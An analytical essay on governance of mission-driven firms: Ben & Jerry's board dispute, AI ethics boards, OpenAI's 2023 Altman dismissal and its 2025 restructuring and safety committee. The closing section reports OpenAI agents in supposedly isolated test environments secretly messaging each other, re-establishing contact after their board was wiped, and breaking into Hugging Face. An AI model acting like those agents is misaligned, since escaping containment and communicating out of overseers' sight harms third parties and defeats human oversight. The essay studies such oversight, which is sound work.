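A few days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely, according to *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). Co-founder Ben Cohen said the appointments were improper and part of an attempt to undermine the independence of the social mission. A company spokesperson said they gave Ben & Jerry's the governance that the merger agreement required. *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) describes the three as experienced in environmental and social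 justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech. They may well share their predecessors' values, but knowing how their predecessors lost their seats could make them less willing to challenge the company's owner.

The two sides also disagree about funding and conduct. The foundation warned in July that it might have to stop operating, while Magnum said it was firmly committed to funding it (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). Cohen accused Magnum of stopping the brand from criticising Trump, and Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's remained a bold voice for social justice (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum*). Mittal has sued Unilever and Magnum for defamation. Magnum alleged in September that Mittal had been abusive and discriminatory as chair (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says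 Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*).

### Should investors be able to dismiss the guardians?

Fried and Reiter conclude from this history that guardians whom investors cannot dismiss may hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. A purpose such as benefiting society has no agreed measure, so a company cannot pay guardians according to how well they serve it. Without that incentive or the threat of dismissal, nothing forces them to weigh the downsides of a decision or check that it will work. Fried and Reiter call this danger "Ben & Jerry's risk" and think it also materialised at OpenAI in 2023, when the board dismissed its chief executive and then had to take him back.

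Their preferred safeguard is a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of investors remove the guardians. Anthropic's arrangement with the LTBT included one when they wrote. They think investors are most likely to use it against guardians who behave unreasonably. They do not expect investors to use it when humanity is truly in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention.

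The standard criticism of guardians is the opposite, that they will do too little. Scholars such as Roberto Tallarita argue that a company's need for money will wear down even an inventive governance structure. On this view a kill switch makes things worse, because guardians who expect dismissal will give way before anyone has to vote. Fried and Reiter concede that a kill switch makes this more likely. Fried told Gioino that he expects guardians to back off if investors really dislike their plans. He meant this as a point in the kill switch's favour, but it is also the behaviour that critics object to.

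Suppose an AI developer's guardians think a new model has a 5 percent chance of helping to cause a catastrophe, and they want a six-month delay that would cost the company a tenth of its value. Investors put the chance at 0.1 percent. They would bear the whole cost of the delay but only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, since most of its victims would own no shares. The investors could in good faith vote to dismiss the guardians. Fried and Reiter's reassurance covers cases where the danger is plain to everyone, but a company needs a guardian more when the evidence is still unclear.

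*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, attributes the problem at Ben & Jerry's to its owner. It argues that a subsidiary with a social purpose is dangerously exposed to an unrestrained parent company, and that the parent should owe the subsidiary something like a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in another's interest.

### What Ben & Jerry's can and cannot settle

The facts fit this second diagnosis at least as well as Fried and Reiter's. The directors were responsible for the brand but did not control the chief executive, the staff or the budget, and could not stop Unilever from transferring the local rights. If they had been able to block the transfer, Zinger's licence would have expired. Unilever's investors might have suffered more, but the directors would have got what they wanted. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the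 limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

A kill switch might have made the directors back down in 2021 and spared Unilever the fight. The ice cream would have stayed on sale in the West Bank with or without one. The main difference for the directors' cause is that Zinger would have remained a licensee.

It is also unclear which purpose the directors defeated. Fried and Reiter argue that the mission in the contract concerned sustainability, charity and farming, that the company's charter called it "nonpartisan", and that the directors strayed from it by taking a position on Israel. If so, the sale to Zinger thwarted the directors' own cause and left the contractual mission mostly untouched. The directors would still have failed as guardians by taking up a new cause. But a narrower statement of purpose, and a court able to hold guardians to it, would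 address that failure more directly than a vote of investors who may dislike the purpose.

The directors were also less secure than the contract implied, since Magnum got rid of them all within about two months of taking over. Fried and Reiter answer that whether this was legal is disputed, and that everyone had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years, long enough to do a great deal of damage.

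The sample is also small. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that combine outside investors with guardians whose mission may sharply conflict with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Novo Nordisk and Hershey because the bodies that control them have aims close to those of investors, and Bosch and Patagonia because they have no outside investors. Of the three, only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had guardians whom investors could not remove, and both had a public crisis. Even if only one in three such arrangements failed this badly, two picked at random would both fail about one time in nine. The board at Ben & Jerry's had also worked tolerably for twenty years before its crisis.

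There is even less evidence for the kill switch, because Anthropic's is the only example and nobody has tested it. Fried told Gioino that others might copy the structure if it works for ten or fifteen years. We think the Ben & Jerry's case is better evidence against giving a board large responsibilities and little power than for letting investors dismiss a board.

### Ethics boards that could only advise

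The Ben & Jerry's directors at least had a contract to sue over. Most ethics boards that technology companies have set up had no power to block anything. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reviews several of these boards and lists the choices a company makes in designing one.

In 2019 Google announced an eight-member external advisory council on advanced technology. The council planned to meet four times a year and publish summaries of its discussions. Employees petitioned against some of the members, and one member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly. Google closed the council a week after announcing it, before it had reviewed anything.

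The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted three years. It had eleven members, held two official meetings a year and published reports. In June 2022 Axon announced that it would develop drones armed with Tasers for use in schools, and Schuett and colleagues write that the company had not consulted the board first. Nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon paused the project at about the same time, so the resignations and public criticism may have achieved what the board had no formal power to do. But members can resign in protest only once. Axon's next ethics council gave feedback on a limited number of products.

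| Body | Members | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Google's external council | 8 | Advise |
| Axon's first ethics board | 11 | Advise and publish reports |
| Microsoft's AETHER committee | 20 | Advise the leadership from inside the company |
| Meta's Oversight Board | 22 | Overrule decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram |

Schuett and colleagues found that Meta's board was the only one whose decisions bound the company. Their design choices help to explain why.

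A board's legal form matters most. An internal board consists of employees, and senior managers can dissolve it whenever they like. It is also very hard to make its decisions legally binding, because the company would be making a promise to itself. An external board can be a separate legal entity with a contract that the company must honour. (OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee fits neither type, because its members are directors of the foundation that controls the company.)

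An internal board is better informed than an external one because its members know whom to ask, while outsiders see mostly what the company chooses to send them. An internal committee at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. So advice from inside can shape a decision when managers are willing to listen, but employees are in a poor position to insist if managers refuse.

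Schuett and colleagues point out that even with a binding contract, a board cannot physically make a company obey, and that the worst legal consequence of defiance is liability for breach of contract. If a company expects to earn $1 billion from releasing a model and the penalty is $50 million, it may release the model anyway and pay. The contract could set a larger penalty, but the company has to agree to it beforehand.

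Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee should often choose the first members and that the board should then choose their successors. They would require a special majority and a special reason to remove a member, and would never let a company remove someone for the substance of a decision. This resembles the self-appointing, secure board that Fried and Reiter warn investors about. The danger is small if the board only gives advice, because the company can ignore it. Both the danger and the reason for protecting members grow with the board's powers.

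Money is the other source of dependence. Axon paid the board's members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, which is enough for occasional advice but not for examining complex systems. A company that pays a board directly can also threaten to stop, much as Unilever stopped funding the foundation. Schuett and colleagues therefore prefer indirect funding.

### Why Meta's board could give orders

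Meta addressed several of these problems. It paid several years of funding in advance into a purpose trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. The board had a budget of $20 million a year, and members reportedly earned six-figure salaries for part-time work. They serve three-year terms, renewable twice, and decide cases by a majority of those present. But Meta appoints the trustees and the advance funding eventually runs out, so the board isn't fully independent of it.

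The board's binding power is also narrow. It can order Meta to restore a post that the company took down, but it cannot stop the launch of a product or an AI model. Overturning a decision about one post does Meta almost no harm, which is probably a large part of why the company agreed to be bound. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to oppose a board with binding powers because it would take power from them. Companies should resist most where a board's refusal would harm them most, such as over the release of a new model.

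When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board but never published the members' names. DeepMind's founders later spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 and kept full ownership.

The timing of the two negotiations probably mattered. The Ben & Jerry's directors obtained their powers before the sale, when Unilever still needed their agreement. DeepMind's founders negotiated when Google already owned the laboratory and paid for its staff and computers. They could have threatened to leave, but Google did not need their consent to keep the laboratory.

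## Why did OpenAI's board reverse its dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023?

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal control that DeepMind's founders could not get from Google. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board used it to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. No court had overruled the directors, and OpenAI's investors had no votes to overrule them.

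Much of the detail comes from the 2026 trial of *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, accused Altman and others of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. The jury ruled against Musk in May, but by then several people involved in the dismissal had testified. Their accounts call for some caution because they were recalling events from about two years earlier and few were neutral. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, has since started his own AI company and holds a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

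### A board above the investors

In 2019 OpenAI, until then only a nonprofit, created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's board kept full control of the subsidiary and could replace the chief executive, stop a product or, in principle, close the business. Investors could receive profits up to a cap, which was 100 times their investment for the earliest investors, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $13 billion over five years and supplied the computers OpenAI needed, but it had no seat on the board.

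Three directors left during 2023, which reduced the board to six. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president, worked at OpenAI. The three directors from outside the company were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

The departures made the dismissal possible. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible while most directors were clearly friendly with Altman. Sutskever's vote gave the three outsiders a majority on the six-member board.

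### What the directors thought Altman had kept from them

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) also reports testimony from Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, that the whole board had been extremely concerned about not being told beforehand. Zilis has four children with Musk, so her evidence alone might not count for much, but she and Toner agree on this point.

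The directors also worried about safety reviews. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to examine risky models before release. According to Local News Matters (2026), Toner said that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval, and that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without the safety board reviewing it.

Accounts of what Altman said about GPT-4 Turbo differ. Local News Matters reports that he told the directors the model needed no review. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Sutskever included this episode in his complaint to the directors,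 but admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through a review.

That complaint was a 52-page memo, which the outside directors had asked Sutskever to write. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Most of the evidence was screenshots from Murati. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, adds that the directors also objected to Altman's ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, which they believed he had not properly disclosed.

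McCauley told the court that the nonprofit's structure was supposed to resist pressure from investors, but that it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. According to Piedmont Exedra, she and her colleagues seriously doubted that they could trust what Altman told them.

Altman denies deceiving anyone. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to California Insider. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and said he had disclosed his conflicts of interest and stayed out of decisions where appropriate. The findings of WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for the new board, partly support him. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and the cause was a loss of trust,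 not a concern about product safety. OpenAI published only this summary, and Zilis complained at the trial that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

There is strong evidence that the directors sometimes learned of important events late and that four of them no longer trusted Altman. Two of his most senior executives also distrusted him. Whether he lied is still disputed. The trial did not settle the question because the jury had to decide Musk's claims, not whether the board had been right.

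### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November the three outside directors and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman by video call on Friday. In public they said only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no example. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he left the company the same day.

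Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no warning. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports his testimony that he asked directors why they dismissed Altman and could not get a clear answer. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* describes a staff meeting where Sutskever suggested the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI's technology benefited all of humanity. Some employees took this to mean that the directors thought the company was moving too fast, which was not the reason the directors had announced.

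Over the weekend the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Meanwhile, Nadella said Microsoft needed only 24 hours to finish the legal work for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and potentially much of OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea, and said the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not know which side had approached the other first.

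By Sunday the directors were both negotiating with Altman and looking for his replacement. Altman texted Murati to ask why the board had "been saying all weekend they wanted me back". D'Angelo was trying to get his colleagues to agree on a new board, but Altman and Nadella had told him that his plan would not work. That day the board issued a statement saying that it stood by its decision and that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Murati refused to sign it. The directors then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch.

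On Monday 20 November, employees sent the board a letter threatening to quit and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions. Field reports that more than 750 employees eventually signed, and Gioino puts the workforce at 770, which makes the share roughly 97 percent.

With Altman and Brockman gone, the three outside directors held three of the board's four seats and could have kept outvoting Sutskever after he changed his mind. But on Tuesday they gave way, and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a director.

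Altman testified that he had been willing to return only if a stable board that "would work with me" replaced the old one. Jurors also saw messages in which he and Nadella discussed possible directors. Microsoft still had no right to appoint directors, but Nadella, its chief executive, had a say in choosing who would oversee its partner, OpenAI.

### Why almost everyone signed

The letter's signatories objected to how the directors had dismissed Altman and to the replacement of Murati after two days. There is no reason to doubt that many were sincere, since they had received hardly any explanation and most of the leaders they knew wanted Altman back.

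Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion or more. The sale would have let many employees turn their shares into cash, but they stood to get far less, or nothing, if the company fell apart. The purchase went ahead in early 2024, after Altman's return.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave credible. A researcher who resigns alone risks a salary and a place on a good team. Microsoft had the necessary computers and was offering to hire the whole team, so each employee risked less by leaving if the others left too. Early signatures probably also put pressure on others to sign. Supporters of Altman were posting hearts and slogans online, the letter carried names, and once several hundred colleagues had signed, a missing name would have stood out. The final count therefore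 does not measure how many employees would have chosen Altman in private, or how many would really have moved to Microsoft.

### What the board had and what it lacked

| Test | OpenAI's board in November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The directors themselves, though Altman had invited at least one of them to join |
| What may it decide? | Everything, including who runs the company |
| What does it get to know? | Mostly what the chief executive and his colleagues choose to tell it |
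| Who can remove or abolish it? | Nobody outside the board |
| Who can enforce its duties? | Chiefly the state attorneys general |

Few companies have had a guardian with as much legal power and security of tenure as OpenAI's board. The clear weakness in its formal position was its limited access to information, which gave the directors a reason to dismiss Altman and then left them badly equipped to defend the dismissal.

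The directors' case against Altman relied heavily on Murati. Sutskever's memo named several other people who might confirm parts of it, but he did not speak to them and knew of no other director who had. He said in his deposition that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. When Murati sided with Altman, the directors lost the person best able to explain their decision to employees. Toner accused Murati of waiting to see which side would win without realizing that her own support would decide it.

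Murati testified that her concerns had been entirely about management, and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. An executive can complain at length about her boss without wanting him abruptly dismissed, and the directors seem not to have confirmed beforehand how she would respond.

The directors prepared in secret because they were afraid of what Altman would do if he found out. Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". That fear may have been reasonable. Altman was a director, and after Toner co-wrote a paper that included criticism of OpenAI, he and Sutskever had recently discussed whether she should leave the board. But secrecy prevented the directors from winning over other executives, warning Microsoft or finding a permanent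 successor. Unlike the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which had its replacements ready, OpenAI's directors had an interim chief executive who would not defend their decision, and within three days they had to find another.

The directors also never gave staff a proper explanation. They may have wanted to protect the people who had confided in them, and Altman's texts mention possible lawsuits, so a lawyer might well have advised silence. But employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. The material in Sutskever's memo would not have convinced everyone, but some who signed the letter might have hesitated if they had known their chief scientist and chief technology officer had supplied it.

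Finally, OpenAI had no other source of capital and computing power ready. Anthropic was the only alternative partner known to have talked to the directors that weekend, and it was a much smaller rival led by people who had left OpenAI. Microsoft had less reason than the board to fear OpenAI's collapse. Nadella told the court that if OpenAI had imploded, Microsoft would still have had its own position in the technology. Earlier in 2023, Zilis and her fellow directors had approved a contract that gave Microsoft greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property.

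### Could a better board have won?

One reading of these events is that no oversight body can resist pressure from staff and suppliers. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion article, described the board and its nonprofit "firewall" as unable to withstand the power of money. Fried, who sees "Ben & Jerry's risk" here too, pointed out to Gioino that Altman stayed while the directors who cared about safety left, as did several leading researchers later. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in that field.

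The directors could have had reason to give in even if they cared nothing about money. A board charged with protecting the public can, as a last resort, let the company fail. That is a serious threat to investors and employees, but it protects the public only if the work stops or passes to someone more careful. Neither was likely in November 2023. If the directors had refused to yield and the employees had carried out their threat to join Microsoft, much the same team would have gone on building much the same models there, with no nonprofit above them. The directors would have kept control of OpenAI, but with very few employees left. A director who thought only of humanity could reasonably have preferred a compromise that kept D'Angelo on the board and included an outside investigation.

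The other reading is that the structure could have worked, but these directors used it badly. Nadella called their conduct "amateur city", though he was hardly a neutral judge. Sutskever's criticism carries more weight because he was one of the directors. He said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had also badly misjudged the employees he worked with every day, expecting them not to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal.

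The directors had the right to dismiss Altman. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board is responsible for choosing and evaluating its chief executive, and may dismiss one who does not advance its mission. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer for his opinion, and OpenAI called three experts to dispute his broader criticism of its governance, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. But the board's opponents did not need to prove that it had exceeded its powers to get the dismissal reversed.

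The board's mistakes probably explain much of why it lost so quickly and so completely. Fewer than 97 percent of employees would probably have signed the letter if Murati and Sutskever had explained the memo to them in person on Friday. The directors could also have commissioned an outside investigation before dismissing Altman, instead of leaving that to their successors. A dismissal based on a law firm's findings would have been harder to call a coup, and the investigation would have tested the second-hand parts of the case.

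Even with better preparation, the board would still have needed most senior researchers to stay and Microsoft to keep supplying computers. Both had strong financial reasons to prefer a chief executive who had made OpenAI very valuable. A careful board might have had a fair chance of replacing Altman in 2023, but OpenAI's reliance on one main supplier and the approaching large sale of employees' shares made that chance smaller than the board's legal powers implied.

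The dismissal was also an unusually hard test of the board's power because it gave employees a popular person to rally around and Microsoft someone to hire. If the directors had instead delayed GPT-4 Turbo until the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it, employees might have complained about the delay but would have had much less reason to leave together. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about whether an oversight body can hold back a single model than about whether it can remove the person who built the company.

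## Does OpenAI's nonprofit still control the company?

OpenAI's nonprofit kept all its legal powers after the 2023 crisis, but in December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the company. Under the proposal, a new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity that funded health care, education and science.

The nonprofit is a charity incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervise it. After a review of just over a year, they let OpenAI restructure on 28 October 2025. In return, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The terms are in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of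 OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same ones.

In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, compares the resulting structure with the old one and with OpenAI's first plan. OpenAI uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
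|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Directs the company | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the company's directors and approves safety decisions |
| Mission outranks profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2 percent, plus all profits above a cap | Reportedly 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus more shares if their value rises tenfold |
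| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |

### Class N shares

The Foundation's control comes from its Class N shares. As long as it holds them, its board alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. These rights do not depend on its financial stake, so the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the company's directors.

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

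- change its mission
- sell itself or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors
- change its governance guidelines, or amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N shares

A golden share might carry much the same list of vetoes, but the Foundation can also replace the directors who make the proposals.

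Shareholders can also remove directors, but this takes two thirds of the votes, and they can remove at most a third of the board, or three of the nine directors, in any twelve months. If each ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90 percent of the remaining votes, so Microsoft could block the removal with its 27 percent. The Foundation would choose the replacements for any directors removed. The other shareholders have no vote on the Foundation's own board.

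This power is much weaker than the kill switch that Fried and Reiter recommend. Not For Private Gain still objects to it because shareholders could use it against directors who seem too devoted to the mission.

A more serious gap is that the memorandum lets the Foundation give up its Class N shares if its board decides to. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general 21 days before it consents to a change of control, which gives the state time to sue but no veto.

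### Only the mission counts on safety

OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. Suppose a three-month delay to a model would cost $5 billion and remove a small risk of a serious cyberattack. The directors would have to disregard the shareholders' loss, which directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh against the risk.

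However, the rule lets directors consider commercial interests if they believe doing so serves the mission. For example, a director may believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of its rivals, and that staying ahead takes revenue. The memorandum also does not define which decisions count as safety and security issues. Pricing and most hiring presumably do not, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying.

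Fortune (2026) reports that the mission statement in the nonprofit's 2025 tax form no longer mentions safety. The omission matters less than it appears to, because the legally important wording is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the memorandum kept that wording. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI.

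The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is meant to apply the mission to particular models. It oversees safety practices in model development and release, and it can require changes or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also requires the company to sign a contract that gives the SSC an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions.

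The SSC's chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but may attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the committee since before the restructuring. The committee has had its authority since September 2024, so the attorneys general mostly preserved existing powers.

### What the nonprofit gave up

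The nonprofit's largest financial loss was the removal of the profit cap. Under the old rules, an early investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. Now the investor keeps all $3 billion, and the nonprofit depends on its own shares.

The new terms are better for the Foundation if OpenAI is moderately successful, since 26 percent is far more than 2 percent. They are probably worse if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders once imagined, which is the outcome the cap was meant for. OpenAI has not published enough about the caps to show how valuable it would have to become for the old terms to be better.

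The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring. In March 2026 investors put in another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22 percent but rose in value to roughly $190 billion.

The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition fears this will make the Foundation favour speed over caution. The directors would not keep the money themselves, but like Hershey's trustees, they could want it for their cause. They could reason that a higher share price would pay for more medical research, which also serves humanity. The rule against considering shareholders' interests does not clearly forbid this reasoning, because the shareholder is a charity with the same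 mission.

The nonprofit also lost its special authority over AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. According to the coalition's 2025 statement, that is no longer possible. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft also gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier, though OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The end of exclusivity gave OpenAI more freedom to find other suppliers, which the 2023 board had lacked.

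### Two delays

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of models. He also said the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had delayed models on many other occasions. He reported no pushback from the company.

The Safety and Security Committee has delayed models, which is more than most of the ethics boards in Schuett and colleagues' review could do. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop something is only a claim until somebody uses it, and the committee has used its power. But the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why, and some of the delays may have come before the restructuring. The lack of pushback could mean that the company accepts the committee's authority, or that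 the committee has asked only for delays that barely affect the business. A two-week delay to finish a test is much easier to accept than holding back a flagship model for six months while a rival sells one.

The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. If a committee regularly asks for missing data, managers have a reason to collect it before asking for approval. This kind of influence is mostly invisible to the public, so a count of two formal requests may understate what the SSC does.

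### Nine people with two jobs

Nine of the Foundation's eleven board members are also directors of the company it controls. At the time of the restructuring, experts and advocates told CalMatters (2025) that the for-profit company could end up in charge in practice.

If Kolter and one colleague who serves only on the Foundation's board wanted to remove the company's directors for neglecting safety, they would need six of eleven votes, so at least four of the company's directors would have to vote with them. Directors who serve on both boards must attend yearly training on their separate duties, but the memorandum assigns part of that training to the company's own chief compliance officer.

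One advantage of the overlap between the nonprofit's board and the company's is that the shared directors know what the company's board knows. But OpenAI has far more shared directors than the one or two that seemed to work best at Danish foundations.

Many directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six such directors when the Foundation's board had ten members. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run banks that are OpenAI customers. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo hold shares.

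The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent. A director who runs one of the company's customers has a fairly weak reason to push for a model's early release, while a director who owns shares in a supplier has a stronger one. Such ties do not predict everything a director will do, since D'Angelo already ran Quora when he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

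EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, wants a charity independent of the company to control the nonprofit's assets, according to a press release from the Economic Security Project. The Foundation could take a smaller step in that direction by replacing the directors who sit on both boards. It wouldn't need anyone's permission, since its board controls appointments to both.

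### No visible staff

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and nobody outside OpenAI has found evidence that any staff work for them. By early September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive and no known employee assigned to oversee the company.

When asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain cites this as a sign that the Foundation does not take its oversight role seriously. A single remark in answer to a question about research is limited evidence, but it fits the pattern of hiring.

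If the SSC has no staff, the Foundation's board has probably not insisted on any. The memorandum requires the company to supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The Foundation could also pay for its own experts. Twenty people at $1 million each would cost 2 percent of the $1 billion that it planned in March to spend over the following year.

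OpenAI also has not published the September 2024 resolution that set out the SSC's authority, the contract that gives it a right of approval, or the agreement on staff and resources. Without these documents, outsiders cannot tell whether the company must consult the SSC before it trains a dangerous model or only before it releases one.

### Paul Christiano joins

Within a year of the restructuring, the Foundation had to have a second director who, like Kolter, served only on its own board. It appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. The Foundation said he would also join the SSC and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

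An observer is not a director, so Christiano is not a member of both boards. However, California's memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board ("NFP" is the memorandum's name for the nonprofit). If "current" means a director in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify, and one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. Delaware simply requires two directors who are not on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which is mostly critical of OpenAI, accepts that the appointment met the requirement. Under the stricter reading, eight of ten directors would have served on both boards instead of nine of eleven, so the balance would hardly have changed.

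Christiano probably matters more for his expertise. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded a nonprofit that studies the same problem and worked on tests of frontier models for the US government. He can read a safety evaluation and judge for himself whether the tests were good enough, whereas the directors who dismissed Altman relied on executives for most of their evidence.

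Until Christiano joined, every member of the SSC except Kolter was also a director of the company. Christiano adds expertise to the committee but doesn't solve its shortage of time, because he is keeping his government post at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been running them as agents, meaning programs that carry out long tasks on their own, in supposedly isolated test environments. Not For Private Gain put together a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

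| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents working on separate tasks exchange messages on an improvised board. A team notices in May but does not understand its significance. |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advise that stopping it "was not required". |
| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server. Staff rebuild it, which also wipes the message board. |
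| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations. The agents soon find another way to communicate. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack, which it has reported to law enforcement. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

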